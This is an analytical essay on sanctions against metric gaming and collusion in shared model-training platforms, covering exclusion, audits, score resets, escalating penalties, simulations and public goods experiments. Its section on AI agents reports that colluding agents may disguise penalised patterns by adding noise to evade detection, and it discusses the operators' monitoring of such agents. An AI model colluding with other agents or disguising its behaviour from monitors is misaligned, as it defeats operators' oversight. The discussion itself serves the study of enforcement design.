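
Exclusion removes a client from the platform. The operator can enforce it alone by refusing the client's updates, so it works even on clients that can't pay a fine. Public bodies use it too. Idowu and colleagues report that the World Bank debarred one contractor for two years over collusion and fraud in an airport project in Madagascar, and another for four and a half years over collusion and corruption in a rural development project in the Philippines.

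Exclusion, unlike a fine, deprives the platform of data. Suppose three of thirty equally large hospitals hold all the scans of a rare condition, in equal shares. Excluding one of them removes a thirtieth of the platform's data but a third of its examples of that condition. The model loses nothing on the rare condition if the hospital had been gaming by leaving those scans out of its training, but if the hospital had been honest, excluding it harms the model in the same way that gaming would have. False alarms therefore do the most harm when they hit clients with unusual data, and those clients may also be the most likely to trigger them.

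Exclusion also harms the client's partners. If the operator excludes one of two partners on the hypothetical platform for 13 rounds, the other loses the extra 4 per round from cooperation, a total of about 27 in present value, even though no audit has flagged that partner. The excluded client cannot recover the missed rounds even if it wins an appeal, whereas a refund undoes most of the harm of a mistaken fine.

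Excluding some clients can cause others to leave. Kim and colleagues model honest clients that stay only while the platform is worth more to them than their alternatives, and its value rises with the number that stay. In one of their numerical examples, the tipping point is half of the honest clients remaining. By their formula, a platform that still has 45 per cent of them falls to 18 per cent in the next round and almost none in the one after, while a platform with 55 per cent rises to 82 per cent and then to nearly all. An operator close to a tipping point could therefore lose most of its clients by excluding a few.

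The paper is inconsistent about how stronger sanctions affect this risk. They raise participation in its theorem but lower it in its numerical curves. Either could happen in practice, because sanctions protect honest clients from gaming but also expose them to false alarms.

### How many rounds of exclusion are enough

The cost of exclusion depends on how much the missed rounds are worth. As a simplification, suppose that every client has the same stake, a place worth 2 per round, and values each round at 90 per cent of the one before it (a discount factor of 0.9). Missing the next k rounds then costs

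$$2\,(0.9 + 0.9^2 + \cdots + 0.9^k) = 18\,(1 - 0.9^k)$$

| Length of exclusion | Cost to the client |
|---|---|
| 5 rounds | 7.4 |
| 10 rounds | 11.7 |
| 13 rounds | 13.4 |
| 20 rounds | 15.8 |
| Permanent | 18.0 |

Setting A needs a sanction of at least 25, so even permanent exclusion is too weak. In setting B, permanent exclusion is too strong because a sanction of 18 would also deter cooperation, but an exclusion of 13 to 20 rounds is within the workable range.

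Clients differ in how much they lose by being excluded. An honest client in setting B has a 7 per cent chance of being wrongly excluded in each round, so its place is worth less than 2 per round. A cooperating client is more likely to be excluded but also earns more. Suppose a client behaves the same way in every round and misses the next 20 rounds each time an audit flags it. Its total expected payoff in present value is 12.9 if it works honestly, 16.0 if it games, and 17.0 if it cooperates and its partners stay on the platform.

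A client with partners does best by cooperating, but a client without partners does best by gaming, even though 20 rounds of exclusion seemed to be enough to deter it. Permanent exclusion doesn't solve this, as the totals become 12.3, 14.3 and 15.5. No length of exclusion deters a client without partners in setting B, because the threat of exclusion also makes honest work less valuable. A fine of 14 avoids the problem because it takes the same amount from every client that can pay.

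### Audits and elimination without money

Some organisations cannot use fines. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet, 2025) studies a planner that repeatedly gives a resource, such as computing time in a non-profit organisation, to one of several agents. In each round, the agents report how much the resource is worth to them, on a scale from 0 to 1. The planner wants to give it to the agent that values it most, so every agent is tempted to exaggerate. After the allocation, the planner can pay for an audit that reveals the winner's true value. It cannot take the resource back, so it punishes a false report by ignoring that agent in all later rounds.

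In the simplest version, the planner audits each winner with the same probability p. An agent gains at most 1 by lying but risks everything it expects to receive later, so truth-telling is the better choice whenever p times that expected future value is at least 1. With K agents and T rounds, Dai and colleagues prove that the expected total value lost to misallocation is at most K(K − 1)/p, and the expected number of audits is pT. For five agents and 10,000 rounds, auditing 10 per cent of winners limits the expected loss to 200 and takes about 1,000 audits. Auditing 1 per cent takes only about 100 audits but raises the limit to 2,000.

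A fixed audit probability wastes audits on agents with a long and valuable future and is too low to deter agents with little left to lose. Dai and colleagues derive an ideal rule that sets the probability at 1 divided by the agent's expected future value. An agent that expects to earn 0.2 per round faces a 5 per cent chance of an audit with 100 rounds left and a 50 per cent chance with ten left. In the last few rounds, even certain elimination cannot deter the agent, so the rule audits it every time it wins, which limits it to one profitable lie.

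The planner doesn't know these future values, so the full mechanism, AdaAudit, estimates them from how often each agent has won. Agents can flag an estimate as wrong. If the estimate for one agent is too high, the planner audits that agent too rarely, and its rivals have a reason to object. If the estimate is too low, the planner audits the agent too often, and the agent itself objects.

Dai and colleagues prove that AdaAudit has an equilibrium in which the total loss is at most K² for K agents, or 25 for five agents, however many rounds there are. Their bound on the number of audits grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so it roughly doubles from a thousand rounds to a million. They do not show that every equilibrium is this good. The proof also assumes that at least one agent always values the resource at or above a known minimum, c, and that agents know how one another's values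 vary.

The savings appear only in very long projects. If each of five agents wins a fifth of the time and c is 0.5, the mechanism's formula requires an audit of every winner in the last 1,040 rounds. A training project with 40 rounds would therefore require an audit of every winner.

These guarantees also assume perfect audits, although Dai and colleagues extend the mechanism to audits that are noisy or that agents can distort. With the false alarms of setting B, permanent elimination would within ten rounds remove about half of all honest clients and 98 per cent of clients that cooperated throughout.

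### Score resets and new accounts

Some platforms pay clients according to a score that each client builds up over time. A reset deletes this score but lets the client stay, so the platform keeps the client's data and the client can continue its partnerships. An operator that has saved the old score can restore it if the reset was a mistake.

The loss from a reset depends mainly on how long the client has been on the platform. Suppose that a client earns nothing from honest work in its first round, and that its earnings rise by 0.1 after each round without a flag until they reach 2. A client earning 2 that loses its score earns 2 less in the next round, 1.9 less in the round after, and so on until its earnings return to 2. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no further flags, the losses are as follows.

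| Rounds without a flag before the reset | Cost of the reset |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 7.7 |
| 20 or more | 10.9 |

The reset alone is too weak for setting B, even against a long-standing client. Adding a fine of 3 would bring the total for such a client to 13.9, within the workable range. A newcomer would need a fine of about 13, so an operator that relies on resets has to fine its newest clients the most.

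Audits in setting B wrongly flag a cooperating client about once every three rounds, so its score rarely has time to grow between resets. Its long-run score-based pay would average about 0.2 per round, compared with 1.0 for an honest client and 2 for a client that is never flagged. The platform also loses information, because after a reset it can't distinguish a reliable client from an unknown one.

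A client that can open a new account can turn any penalty on the old one into a reset. On an open network where this is possible, a long-standing client would lose 10.9 from permanent exclusion instead of 18, and a newcomer would lose only 0.8. Exclusion deters these clients only because new accounts start on low pay, but honest newcomers also lose about 12 of the 20 that a place at full pay would be worth to them. A consortium of hospitals that know one another has less need for low starting pay, because a hospital can hardly rejoin under another name.

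### Sanctions for groups of AI agents

AI agents can start again after a sanction even more easily than organisations can. Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer could replace a sanctioned "Model A" with a "Model A.1" whose parameters differ by 1 per cent. There is no accepted standard for deciding when a modified agent counts as a new one.

The paper matches the methods that people use against collusion, such as fines, debarment and rewards for informants, with possible equivalents for AI agents. Fines become score penalties. For an agent that learns from rewards, a penalty can cover the last several steps, not just the latest, to reach the actions that led to the collusion. For an agent built on a language model, the operator can reject the output and require a new one under stricter limits, or lower the agent's trust score so that it gets less valuable work.

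Exclusion is the equivalent of debarment for agents. The operator can restrict an agent to an area with fewer partners and closer scrutiny, suspend it for a fixed period, or remove it permanently. The operator can impose a harsher penalty after repeated violations or when the evidence is stronger.

The operator can also restrict an agent by closing its communication channels, removing its access to shared memory, shortening its planning horizon or withdrawing some of its tools. These restrictions do more harm to a wrongly flagged cooperator than to a client that games alone. The three hospitals that shared calibration data would lose the channel they needed to cooperate, but a hospital can drop rare classes from its own training data without one.

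Idowu and colleagues support score penalties with an experiment on simulated platforms that learn to set prices. Without intervention, they reliably learned to collude. When the researchers penalised prices above the market average, collusion fell sharply as the penalty grew and almost disappeared under large penalties. The experiment is encouraging, but the penalty was based on a price that anyone could observe. The reported result also measures only the level of collusion, so it does not show whether such penalties would discourage useful cooperation.

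One of the main difficulties that Idowu and colleagues identify is distinguishing harmful coordination from benign behaviour. Agents with similar designs or the same training data may behave alike without coordinating, so similar behaviour is weak evidence of an agreement. In a new application, the operator may also have no baseline for normal competition. Idowu and colleagues warn that overly aggressive sanctions may lead agents to avoid legitimate cooperation altogether.

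Deciding whom to punish is also hard. Collusion among AI agents may emerge from training without any agent or developer planning it, so a sanction may fall on an organisation that never intended the result. Agents that learn which patterns are penalised may disguise them, for example by adding noise so that their actions look less alike.

Operators can get better evidence by rewarding those who report collusion. When the European Commission fined a group of truck manufacturers €2.93 billion in 2016, the manufacturer MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. A platform could similarly spare the first agent that reports an agreement and hands over its records. This would give each member a reason to report first, and the records may show what the group was doing. However, agents could file false reports against rivals, or take turns colluding and confessing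 to collect the reward. The operator would have to verify every report, which may take a lot of work when the evidence comes from inside a neural network.

### Penalties that grow with repetition

An operator that isn't sure about a flag can start with a small penalty and increase it if the flags continue. This is one of the eight principles that the political economist Elinor Ostrom identified in lasting institutions that manage shared resources. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, works through an example based on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do.

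In Harré's version of the prisoner's dilemma, betrayal always saves a player one year in jail. The institution adds a penalty of λk years, where k is the number of times the player has betrayed before and λ sets the severity. Once λk exceeds 1, the penalty outweighs the year saved. If λ is 0.4, the first three betrayals add penalties of 0, 0.4 and 0.8 years, so each still leaves the player better off in that round. The fourth adds 1.2 years, which is more than the betrayal saves. Harré argues that agents that plan ahead will avoid building up a record. He also suggests that old offences could gradually carry less weight, so that an occasional mistake doesn't count against a player forever.

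Fading makes a considerable difference on the hypothetical platform. Suppose that each flag adds a point to a client's record, that points lose 10 per cent of their value each round, and that a flagged client pays a set amount for each point already on its record. A client that is flagged more often pays more often and pays more each time, so its average loss grows with the square of how often it is flagged. The table compares this scheme with a fixed sanction, with each set just high enough that constant gaming brings no more than constant honesty.

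| Average loss per round | Honest client | Cooperating client | Client that always games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting A, fixed sanction of 25 | 0.50 | 1.75 | 10.50 |
| Setting A, about 6.3 per point | 0.02 | 0.28 | 10.02 |
| Setting B, fixed sanction of 13.3 | 0.93 | 4.27 | 10.93 |
| Setting B, about 1.7 per point | 0.07 | 1.53 | 10.07 |

The growing penalty is much gentler on honest and cooperating clients, but it lets clients profit from part-time gaming. In setting A, a client that games in half of all rounds gains 5 per round and loses only about 2.7 to sanctions. It ends up with 4.3 per round, compared with 2.0 for a client that is always honest. To make even occasional gaming unprofitable, the operator would have to charge about eleven times as much per point. A cooperating client would then lose about 3.1 per round, more than under the fixed sanction, so the growing penalty protects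 cooperation only if the operator tolerates some gaming.

They also work badly for a client that audits keep flagging for the same innocent reason, such as a hospital with unusual patients, which could build up a long record of flags without ever gaming the metric. On an open network, a client could also erase its record by opening a new account.

### Leaving a reason to choose the lesser offence

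Penalties can also vary with the seriousness of an offence. If the operator punishes every offence with the maximum penalty, a client that has decided to break the rules has no reason to prefer a minor violation. The economist George Stigler made this point about criminal law. Economists call the incentive to choose a minor offence over a serious one marginal deterrence.

Suppose a client in setting A can drop either two rare classes from its training data, for a gain of 5, or five classes, for a gain of 10. Audits detect either violation with probability 0.42, and the operator permanently excludes clients for both. If permanent exclusion means a loss of 18, as in the simplified calculation, the client can expect a net loss of 2.6 from dropping two classes and a net gain of 2.4 from dropping five, so it drops five. If the operator reduces the penalty for dropping two classes to three rounds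 of exclusion, the expected net gain from dropping two rises to 3.0, and the client does that instead. The client still games the metric, but the model loses two rare classes instead of five. This compromise is useful only because permanent exclusion is too weak to deter both violations in setting A.

The same problem arises when an operator sanctions cooperation and gaming alike. With the exposures of setting C and a sanction of 10, cooperation brings an average of −1 per round and gaming brings 2.5. A client whose partnership is already sanctioned this often would therefore gain by switching to gaming.

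## What simulations of sanctions show

The limits on sanctions calculated so far depend on payoffs and exposures chosen for a hypothetical platform. A simulation can let many clients act at once over repeated rounds and record how welfare and participation change. Kim and colleagues ran a simulated platform at five sanction strengths in the revised version of their paper, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

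### The simulated platform

The platform has a fixed population of clients, each with its own data. In every round, a client takes part if its expected gain exceeds its personal threshold, and the operator takes a weighted average of the updates. Welfare is the model's expected performance, on a scale from 0 to 1, on a mixture of all the clients' data. The metric comes from a different mixture, which gives some clients and groups more weight than the welfare measure does.

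Honest clients train on all their data, while gaming clients concentrate on the data that the public test over-represents and neglect data that matters mainly for welfare. Gaming clients may also alter their updates to raise the metric.

Kim and colleagues ran the platform first with only honest clients and then with 30 per cent of clients gaming. They averaged the results over several random seeds and over the later rounds, after the platform had settled.

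| | All clients honest | 30% of clients gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare | 0.952 | 0.325 |
| Metric | 0.952 | 0.358 |
| Share of clients taking part | 0.952 | 0.638 |

The Price of Gaming is 0.658, so the platform lost about two-thirds of its welfare. Kim and colleagues argue that such a platform is hard to diagnose because the metric and participation still look healthy. This is true only in a limited sense, because the metric exceeds welfare by just 0.033 and, at 0.358, is far below the 0.952 of the honest run. An operator that had seen the platform before the gaming began would notice the drop at once, but one whose clients had gamed from the first day might not, because it would have no earlier value for comparison.

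The loss was far smaller in the Fashion-MNIST run on images of clothing, where the same share of gaming clients raised the public score but lowered accuracy on the neglected classes by only 4 per cent. Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20 and 40 per cent of clients gaming, and the loss grew with the share. They got similar results when they changed which classes the public test left out. In two later experiments with a similar set-up, losses were about 6 per cent in the runs without added noise or a modified metric.

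Part of the difference may come from participation. All thirty clients in the Fashion-MNIST run trained in all forty rounds, whereas participation on the simulated platform fell by a third once some clients gamed. The size of the simulated loss also depends on how the simulator converts gaming into lost welfare, so the two-thirds figure is a poor estimate of how much welfare a real platform would lose. The Fashion-MNIST run is better evidence of the damage from gaming, but it has no rewards, audits or sanctions, so it can't show how clients respond to enforcement.

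### A fivefold increase in the sanction

Kim and colleagues tested sanctions by varying only α and keeping the share of gaming clients at 30 per cent. The figures for a sanction of 0.7 are the same as those for the gaming run above, so the earlier run appears to have included sanctions already.

| Sanction α | Price of Gaming | Welfare | Share taking part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.668 | 0.316 | 63.7% |
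| 0.5 | 0.665 | 0.319 | 63.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.658 | 0.325 | 63.8% |
| 1.0 | 0.651 | 0.332 | 63.6% |
| 1.5 | 0.643 | 0.340 | 63.2% |

Heavier sanctions raised welfare only slightly. With the sanction α at 0.3, the platform's welfare was 0.636 below that of the honest run. Raising α fivefold closed 0.024 of this gap, or about 4 per cent, a gain of about 0.02 per unit of α. At that rate, α would have to exceed 30 for welfare to reach the honest level, but the results do not support extrapolating that far.

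The simulator models the sanction as an expected loss proportional to a violation score, which measures how far a client's behaviour departs from the rules. The experiment therefore varies only the severity of punishment, so it doesn't show what would happen if the operator audited more often or flagged clients on weaker evidence.

The values of α also have no fixed meaning outside the simulator. A sanction of 1.5 could be severe or trivial, depending on how much a client earns by gaming and how high its violation score is. Without those two quantities, readers cannot calculate the minimum sanction or compare the results with the sanctions of 13.3 or 25 on the hypothetical platform.

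### Whether these sanctions are below the cooperation limit

Kim and colleagues interpret the flat participation figures as a sign that sanctions up to 1.5 do not noticeably discourage benign cooperation. They think the sanctions are approaching the minimum needed to deter gaming and are still below the cooperation limit, above which benign cooperation is no longer worthwhile. Even if they are right, the tested sanctions are too weak to be in the workable range, because gaming is still worthwhile below the minimum.

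The simulator cannot locate the minimum sanction, because its clients never switch from gaming to honest work. The experimenters decide at the start which clients are gaming, and a sanction can make those clients leave but can't change their strategy. The appendix describes both gaming and honest clients as choosing what is best for them in each round, but elsewhere the paper says that strategies are fixed, so the choice seems to be only whether to take part.

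This makes the small rise in welfare hard to interpret. Participation fell slightly, so the rise did not come from more clients taking part. Gaming clients may have left while honest ones returned, which would improve the model without changing the total much. The published figures do not separate honest and gaming clients. At a sanction of 0.7, 63.8 per cent of all clients took part, so the rate among honest clients could be anywhere from 48 per cent, if every gaming client took part, to 91 per cent, if none did.

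The simulator also contains no cooperation for sanctions to discourage. Kim and colleagues list coalition formation among their model's omissions. Clients never share calibration data, pool their audits or work together in any other way, so the results would be the same whether a sanction of 1.5 left cooperation unharmed or made it impossible.

Participation is a poor measure of cooperation, because a client that stops cooperating can stay on the platform and work alone. The hypothetical platform shows how much the two can differ. The table gives the expected payoffs per round in audit setting B for a client with willing partners.

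| Sanction | Honest work | Cooperation | Gaming | Client's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.30 | 2.80 | 3.80 | Gaming |
| 14 | 1.02 | 1.52 | 0.52 | Cooperation |
| 20 | 0.60 | −0.40 | −4.40 | Honest work alone |
| 30 | −0.10 | −3.60 | −12.60 | Leaving |

Clients stop benefiting from cooperation when the sanction reaches 16, but honest clients do not leave until it reaches about 28.6. Between these two values, every client stays on the platform but none cooperates, so an operator that tracked only participation would wrongly conclude that its sanctions were harmless.

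A flat participation curve is weak evidence even about how sanctions affect honest clients. Kim and colleagues report averages without their spread, so the fall from 63.7 to 63.2 per cent could be random variation or the start of a decline. The reported values of the Price of Gaming all correspond to the same honest benchmark of 0.952, so the measure would not reflect any loss of clients that heavier sanctions also caused on a platform where nobody games.

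The first version of the paper included a numerical experiment on groups of clients. Kim and colleagues sampled many directions in which a group's rewards might pull it and counted how often the group's behaviour would raise welfare at different sanction strengths. The share of beneficial groups increased as sanctions became stronger, which appears to contradict the idea that heavy sanctions threaten cooperation.

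The result follows from how that version defines a sanction, which reduces manipulation and leaves the useful part of the group's behaviour untouched. Suppose a group's rewards pull it 1 unit towards higher welfare and 3 units towards manipulation. Manipulation lowers welfare by half the square of its size, so welfare changes by 1 − 0.5 × 9 = −3.5 in total. A sanction of 2 cuts manipulation from 3 units to 1, which makes the change 1 − 0.5 = +0.5. A sanction of 8 raises it to about +0.94.

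In this model, a heavier sanction can only improve the group's effect on welfare, because the penalty never falls on useful behaviour. A real audit that confused calibration sharing with copying would penalise both. The experiment also assumes that the group exists, so no member can decide that cooperation is too risky. It therefore shows what sanctions could achieve with perfect audits, but the concern about deterring benign cooperation arises because audits are imperfect.

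### How participation can tip

Sanctions can also drive honest clients off the platform. This can happen suddenly, because each departure makes the platform less valuable to those who remain. Kim and colleagues describe the process with a map, a rule that gives the next round's participation rate from the current one.

In the first version's numerical example, the share of honest clients p in one round leads to the following share in the next:

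$$T(p) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(2.4p - 1.2)/0.08}}$$

The term 2.4p − 1.2 is what a typical honest client gains by staying instead of taking its best alternative. It is negative when fewer than half of the honest clients remain and positive when more than half do. The number 0.08 reflects how much the clients' alternatives differ.

A platform is in a steady state when the map returns the share it started with. This happens when almost nobody takes part, when exactly half do, and when almost everybody does. The middle state is unstable because the slope of the map there is 7.5, so a small deviation becomes about 7.5 times as large in the next round.

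| Share at the start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 43% | 10% | 0% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 57% | 90% | 100% |

Two platforms with the same rules can therefore end up one full and the other empty because they started two percentage points apart. The change is abrupt because the clients are so similar. If the spread of their alternatives were 0.6 or more instead of 0.08, the slope at the middle point would be at most 1 and small deviations would no longer grow. Some clients would then leave early, and others would stay even as the platform shrank.

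The revised paper claims that in its simulator the same rules produce either a high-welfare or a low-welfare outcome, depending on the share of gaming clients. However, the two baseline runs use different populations, one with no gaming clients and the other with 30 per cent. The runs would demonstrate tipping only if the same population settled in different states from different starting points, as it does in the formula above.

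The effect of sanctions on the tipping point is less clear, because the theorem and the figure in the first version imply opposite effects. The theorem includes the benefit of reduced gaming, so stronger sanctions raise the map and the platform can recover from a lower share. The formula behind the figure treats the sanction only as a cost, which lowers the map.

Kim and colleagues also make a slip in defining the share of clients that stay. They write it as 1 minus the share whose alternatives are worth less than the platform, which gives the share that would leave. Their numerical example uses the more sensible form, without the subtraction.

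That numerical example cannot settle the question about sanctions, because α cancels out. The formula sets the platform's basic value at α − 1.2, then subtracts α to account for sanctions. This leaves 2.4p − 1.2 for any value of α, so a platform follows the same path with no sanctions as with extremely heavy ones.

To see the effect of a loss that does not cancel out, suppose false alarms take a fixed amount from every honest client each round and the rest of the formula stays the same.

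| Loss to false alarms | Share of honest clients needed to avoid collapse |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.24 | 62% |
| 0.48 | 73% |
| 0.80 | 91% |
| 0.90 | Collapse from any starting share |

With a loss of 0.90, a typical client on a full platform still gains 2.4 − 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3 by staying. About 2 per cent of clients have alternatives worth more than that, and they leave. The model then becomes a little less valuable to everyone else, so a few more clients leave. Participation falls from 100 per cent to 98, 96, 92 and 78 per cent in the first four rounds, then to 6 per cent in the fifth and practically zero in the sixth. An operator would see three rounds of slight decline and might then have only a round or two left to react.

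The figure in the first version shows the same process. As the sanction increases, the curve moves down until only one stable state is left. Kim and colleagues suggest that a cap on sanctions could keep an operator from reaching this point, and so from removing the uncertainty about where the platform will settle. But the remaining state here has low participation, so a cap would protect the platform.

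On the hypothetical platform, false alarms strongly affect whether honest clients stay. In setting C, with a sanction of 13.3, an honest client loses more to false alarms than its work is worth, so it leaves even if all the others stay. In the other settings honest clients stay at first, but a cascade of departures is possible if the value of their work depends on how many of them remain.

Suppose this value falls in proportion to the number of honest clients, from 2 when all of them take part to 1 when half do. In setting B, an honest client loses about 0.93 per round to the same sanction, so staying is worthwhile only while at least 47 per cent remain. Setting A needs a sanction of 25 to deter gaming, but an honest client loses only 0.50 per round to false alarms, so staying is worthwhile while at least 25 per cent remain. The most severe sanction threatens participation least here because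 setting A rarely flags honest clients.

Sanctions can also help keep honest clients, as the theorem suggests. For example, if gaming has reduced the value of honest work from 2 to 1, a sanction that ends the gaming restores it to 2. Honest clients are then better off by 0.5 if false alarms reduce that value by 0.5, but worse off by 0.5 if false alarms reduce it by 1.5. Whether stronger sanctions raise or lower participation therefore depends on how much damage gaming does and how many honest clients the audits flag. Neither version of the simulations measures how many honest clients are flagged.

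### Firms that learn to game a rule

A better test of deterrence needs participants that can change their behaviour when gaming no longer benefits them. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (Xufeng He, 2026) simulates a market of such firms under machine-readable law, which they can check automatically before they act. This makes the rules easier to follow, but it also makes it easier for a firm to find out how much harm it can do while technically complying. A client that knows a platform's public test is in a similar position.

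The market has 80 firms and runs for 240 periods. In each period, each firm chooses one of seven strategies, from exceeding the required standard to openly breaking the rule. One strategy, loophole shifting, satisfies the written rule but causes more harm than any other except open violation. Ordinary compliance costs a firm nearly three times as much as loophole shifting.

The simulated firms learn by Q-learning, a simple method in which each firm estimates the payoff of every strategy in a given situation and updates the estimate after seeing the result. The payoff is profit minus compliance costs, expected penalties and damage to reputation. Firms also copy profitable competitors, and do so more readily when the rules are clear.

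The simulation compares five ways of regulating this market, each with 30 random seeds. With vague, fixed rules, average harm to consumers was 0.175. Clear, fixed rules raised it to 0.202 because more firms found profitable strategies close to the legal limit. A regulator that adjusted the limit and its audit rate in response to harm reduced it to 0.194, but firms clustered near the limit almost as much as before because many of them moved to the new limit.

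The most effective design for clear rules, which He calls adaptive anti-gaming, reduced harm to 0.177. It spreads audits partly at random so firms cannot predict them exactly. It also has an outcome check, which can trigger an intervention when a noisy, partly delayed signal suggests that a firm is causing harm, even if the firm complies with the written rule. The operator of a training platform could get such a signal by testing the model on hidden data that includes the rare cases.

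He then removed parts of this design one at a time, using 12 seeds, and compared it with a version that only increased the number of audits.

| Design | Audit probability | Consumer harm | Share of firms using loopholes | Rate of interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full anti-gaming design | 0.120 | 0.177 | 0.128 | 0.099 |
| Without random audits | 0.120 | 0.179 | 0.125 | 0.099 |
| Without the outcome check | 0.120 | 0.197 | 0.119 | 0.047 |
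| More audits only | 0.160 | 0.196 | 0.119 | 0.052 |

The version with more audits ran a third more than the full design, yet harm was about 11 per cent higher. Most of the full design's advantage came from the outcome check. Removing that check raised harm to 0.197, while removing the random audits made little difference. This suggests that what an audit can detect matters as much as how often it takes place. An audit that tests only whether a firm is within the written limit will pass a harmful firm that has found a loophole, however often the audit is repeated.

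Under the full design, 12.8 per cent of firms used the loopholes, slightly more than the 11.9 per cent under more audits alone. Total harm still fell because other firms moved from more harmful strategies to ordinary or minimal compliance. An operator that counted only one kind of gaming could therefore see it increase while welfare improved, or decline while clients moved to something worse.

He also varied the size of the penalties. This is the closest available counterpart to Kim and colleagues' sanction experiment, with participants that can respond. The table shows the share of firms that chose to break the rule openly.

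| | Clear, fixed rules | Anti-gaming design |
|---|---|---|
| Low penalties | 0.555 | 0.429 |
| High penalties | 0.485 | 0.310 |

Under fixed rules, higher penalties reduced open violation by about 13 per cent. Switching to the anti-gaming design reduced it by 23 per cent without any increase in penalties. Higher penalties were more effective under that design, reducing open violation by 28 per cent. This matches the payoff formula, in which a larger penalty adds more to a firm's expected loss when the firm is more likely to incur it.

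Even with high penalties and fixed rules, almost half the firms broke the rule openly, possibly because audits detected few violations. In the main runs with clear, fixed rules, 27.1 per cent of firms were over the legal limit in an average period, but audits flagged only 4.1 per cent of all firms. Even if every detection was correct, at least 85 per cent of violations went unpunished.

The exact numbers have little meaning outside the simulation because He chose the costs and harms of the seven strategies rather than estimating them from a real market. The comparison between designs is more useful, but it favours an outcome check by assuming that the regulator receives a reasonably informative signal of harm. A platform operator with no test data on rare conditions would not have such a signal.

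The simulation also provides little evidence about excessive enforcement, because the 80 firms cannot leave the market and none of their strategies involves working together for the public good. The rate of interventions was 0.041 under clear, fixed rules and 0.098 under the anti-gaming design. The paper does not break these rates down by how much harm each firm was causing, so some of the extra interventions may have fallen on firms that were doing nothing wrong. If firms had been able to leave or cooperate, the same increase might have deterred some of them from doing business or working with others.

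## Sanctions and cooperation in experiments with people and language models

People in an experiment choose how to respond to sanctions, whereas programmers decide how simulated firms and clients respond. Economists have used experiments with people since about 2000 to study how punishment affects cooperation. Most of these experiments use the public goods game.

### The public goods game with punishment

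In a common version, four players each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Each player then receives 0.4 tokens for every token in the pot, so contributing one token brings the group 1.6 tokens but returns only 0.4 to the contributor. Each player ends up with 32 tokens if everyone contributes everything and 20 if nobody contributes. A player who contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything gets 44.

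Punishment adds a second stage, in which players see what the others contributed and can pay to reduce one another's earnings, typically giving up one token for every three they take away. Nobody receives the tokens spent or taken away. Many people punish free riders, although a player who cared only about money would never do so in the last round, when punishing costs tokens and brings nothing back. Contributions usually rise when punishment is available and everyone can see exactly who contributed what.

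The incentive to free ride in this game is similar to the incentive to game a metric, because the free rider gains privately while the loss is shared by the whole group. Free riding isn't gaming in the strict sense, since there is no score to inflate.

### When contributors sometimes look like free riders

Ambrus and Greiner (2012) introduced false alarms into the game in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*. They put 339 students at the University of New South Wales in fixed groups of three for 50 rounds. In each round, participants either kept 20 tokens or contributed all of them, which gave every member of the group 10 points. A participant who contributed therefore lost 10 points, while the other two gained 20 in total.

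In half of the treatments, everyone saw the true choices. In the others, a participant who contributed had a 10 per cent chance of appearing in the public record as a non-contributor, while non-contributors were always recorded correctly. As an audit for non-contribution, the record had a sensitivity of 100 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent.

In some groups, participants could not punish each other. In the groups with regular punishment, a participant could spend one point to take three from another member, up to that member's earnings in the round. With strong punishment, one point took away six, without that cap. The table shows averages per participant per round. The contributions and the rules of the game determine the earnings before punishment.

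| Records | Punishment | Contribution (out of 20) | Earnings before punishment | Earnings after punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | None | 5.59 | 22.80 | 22.80 |
| Accurate | Regular | 12.40 | 26.20 | 23.66 |
| Accurate | Strong | 17.61 | 28.81 | 25.45 |
| 10% false alarms | None | 4.04 | 22.02 | 22.02 |
| 10% false alarms | Regular | 9.60 | 24.80 | 19.10 |
| 10% false alarms | Strong | 16.04 | 28.02 | 23.48 |

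Punishment raised contributions in every case, and stronger punishment raised them more. Earnings followed the same pattern only when the records were accurate. With false alarms, regular punishment more than doubled contributions, but participants earned about 3 points less per round than they did without punishment. Under strong punishment, they earned about the same as without it. The evidence for the loss under regular punishment is a little mixed, because the loss was statistically significant in a regression on all the data but not in a simple comparison of group averages.

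Ambrus and Greiner found two reasons for the poor result. Participants who were punished despite contributing became less likely to contribute in the next round. With false alarms and regular punishment, groups also kept punishing throughout the 50 rounds, so the costs did not fall. Strong punishment led most groups to cooperate early, so they had less reason to use it later.

The minimum-sanction formula gives a rough estimate of the punishment needed to make a purely self-interested participant contribute. Keeping the tokens brought 10 points more than contributing, and the difference in exposure was 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so a bad record would have had to reduce earnings by about 11 points. The average reduction was about 7 points with regular punishment and 10 with strong punishment, yet participants contributed 80 per cent of the time under strong punishment. Some may have wanted to match their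 partners' contributions or have thought about later rounds. Groups also differed from these averages, and those that cooperated may have been the ones that threatened the most punishment.

Much of the loss in earnings occurs because punishment in the game destroys money. A platform could instead pass its fines on to other clients. If the fined points had gone to other participants and behaviour had stayed the same, only the punishers' own payments would have been lost. Average earnings under regular punishment with false alarms would then have been 24.80 − 1.45 = 23.35, above the 22.02 without punishment. Excluding a client is more like the punishment in the experiment, because the client loses its place and the platform loses the client's data.

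### Punishing on weak evidence

In *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt*, Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni (2010) kept the strength of punishment fixed and varied the accuracy of the information. Their 192 participants in Bonn played ten rounds of the four-player game in fixed groups. Each participant received a separate signal about every other member's contribution. The signal was always right in one treatment, right 90 per cent of the time in another, and right half the time in a third. A wrong signal showed a random number between 0 and 20. A fourth treatment had signals that were right half the time but no punishment. For accurate signals without punishment, the researchers used data from an earlier experiment in the same laboratory.

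Each player had 10 extra tokens per round to keep or spend on punishment. Each would therefore earn 30 if nobody contributed or punished, and 42 if everyone contributed everything and nobody punished.

| Accuracy of signals | Punishment possible | Contribution (out of 20) | Earnings before punishment | Earnings after punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Yes | 16.8 | 40.1 | 36.7 |
| 90% | Yes | 16.4 | 39.8 | 35.5 |
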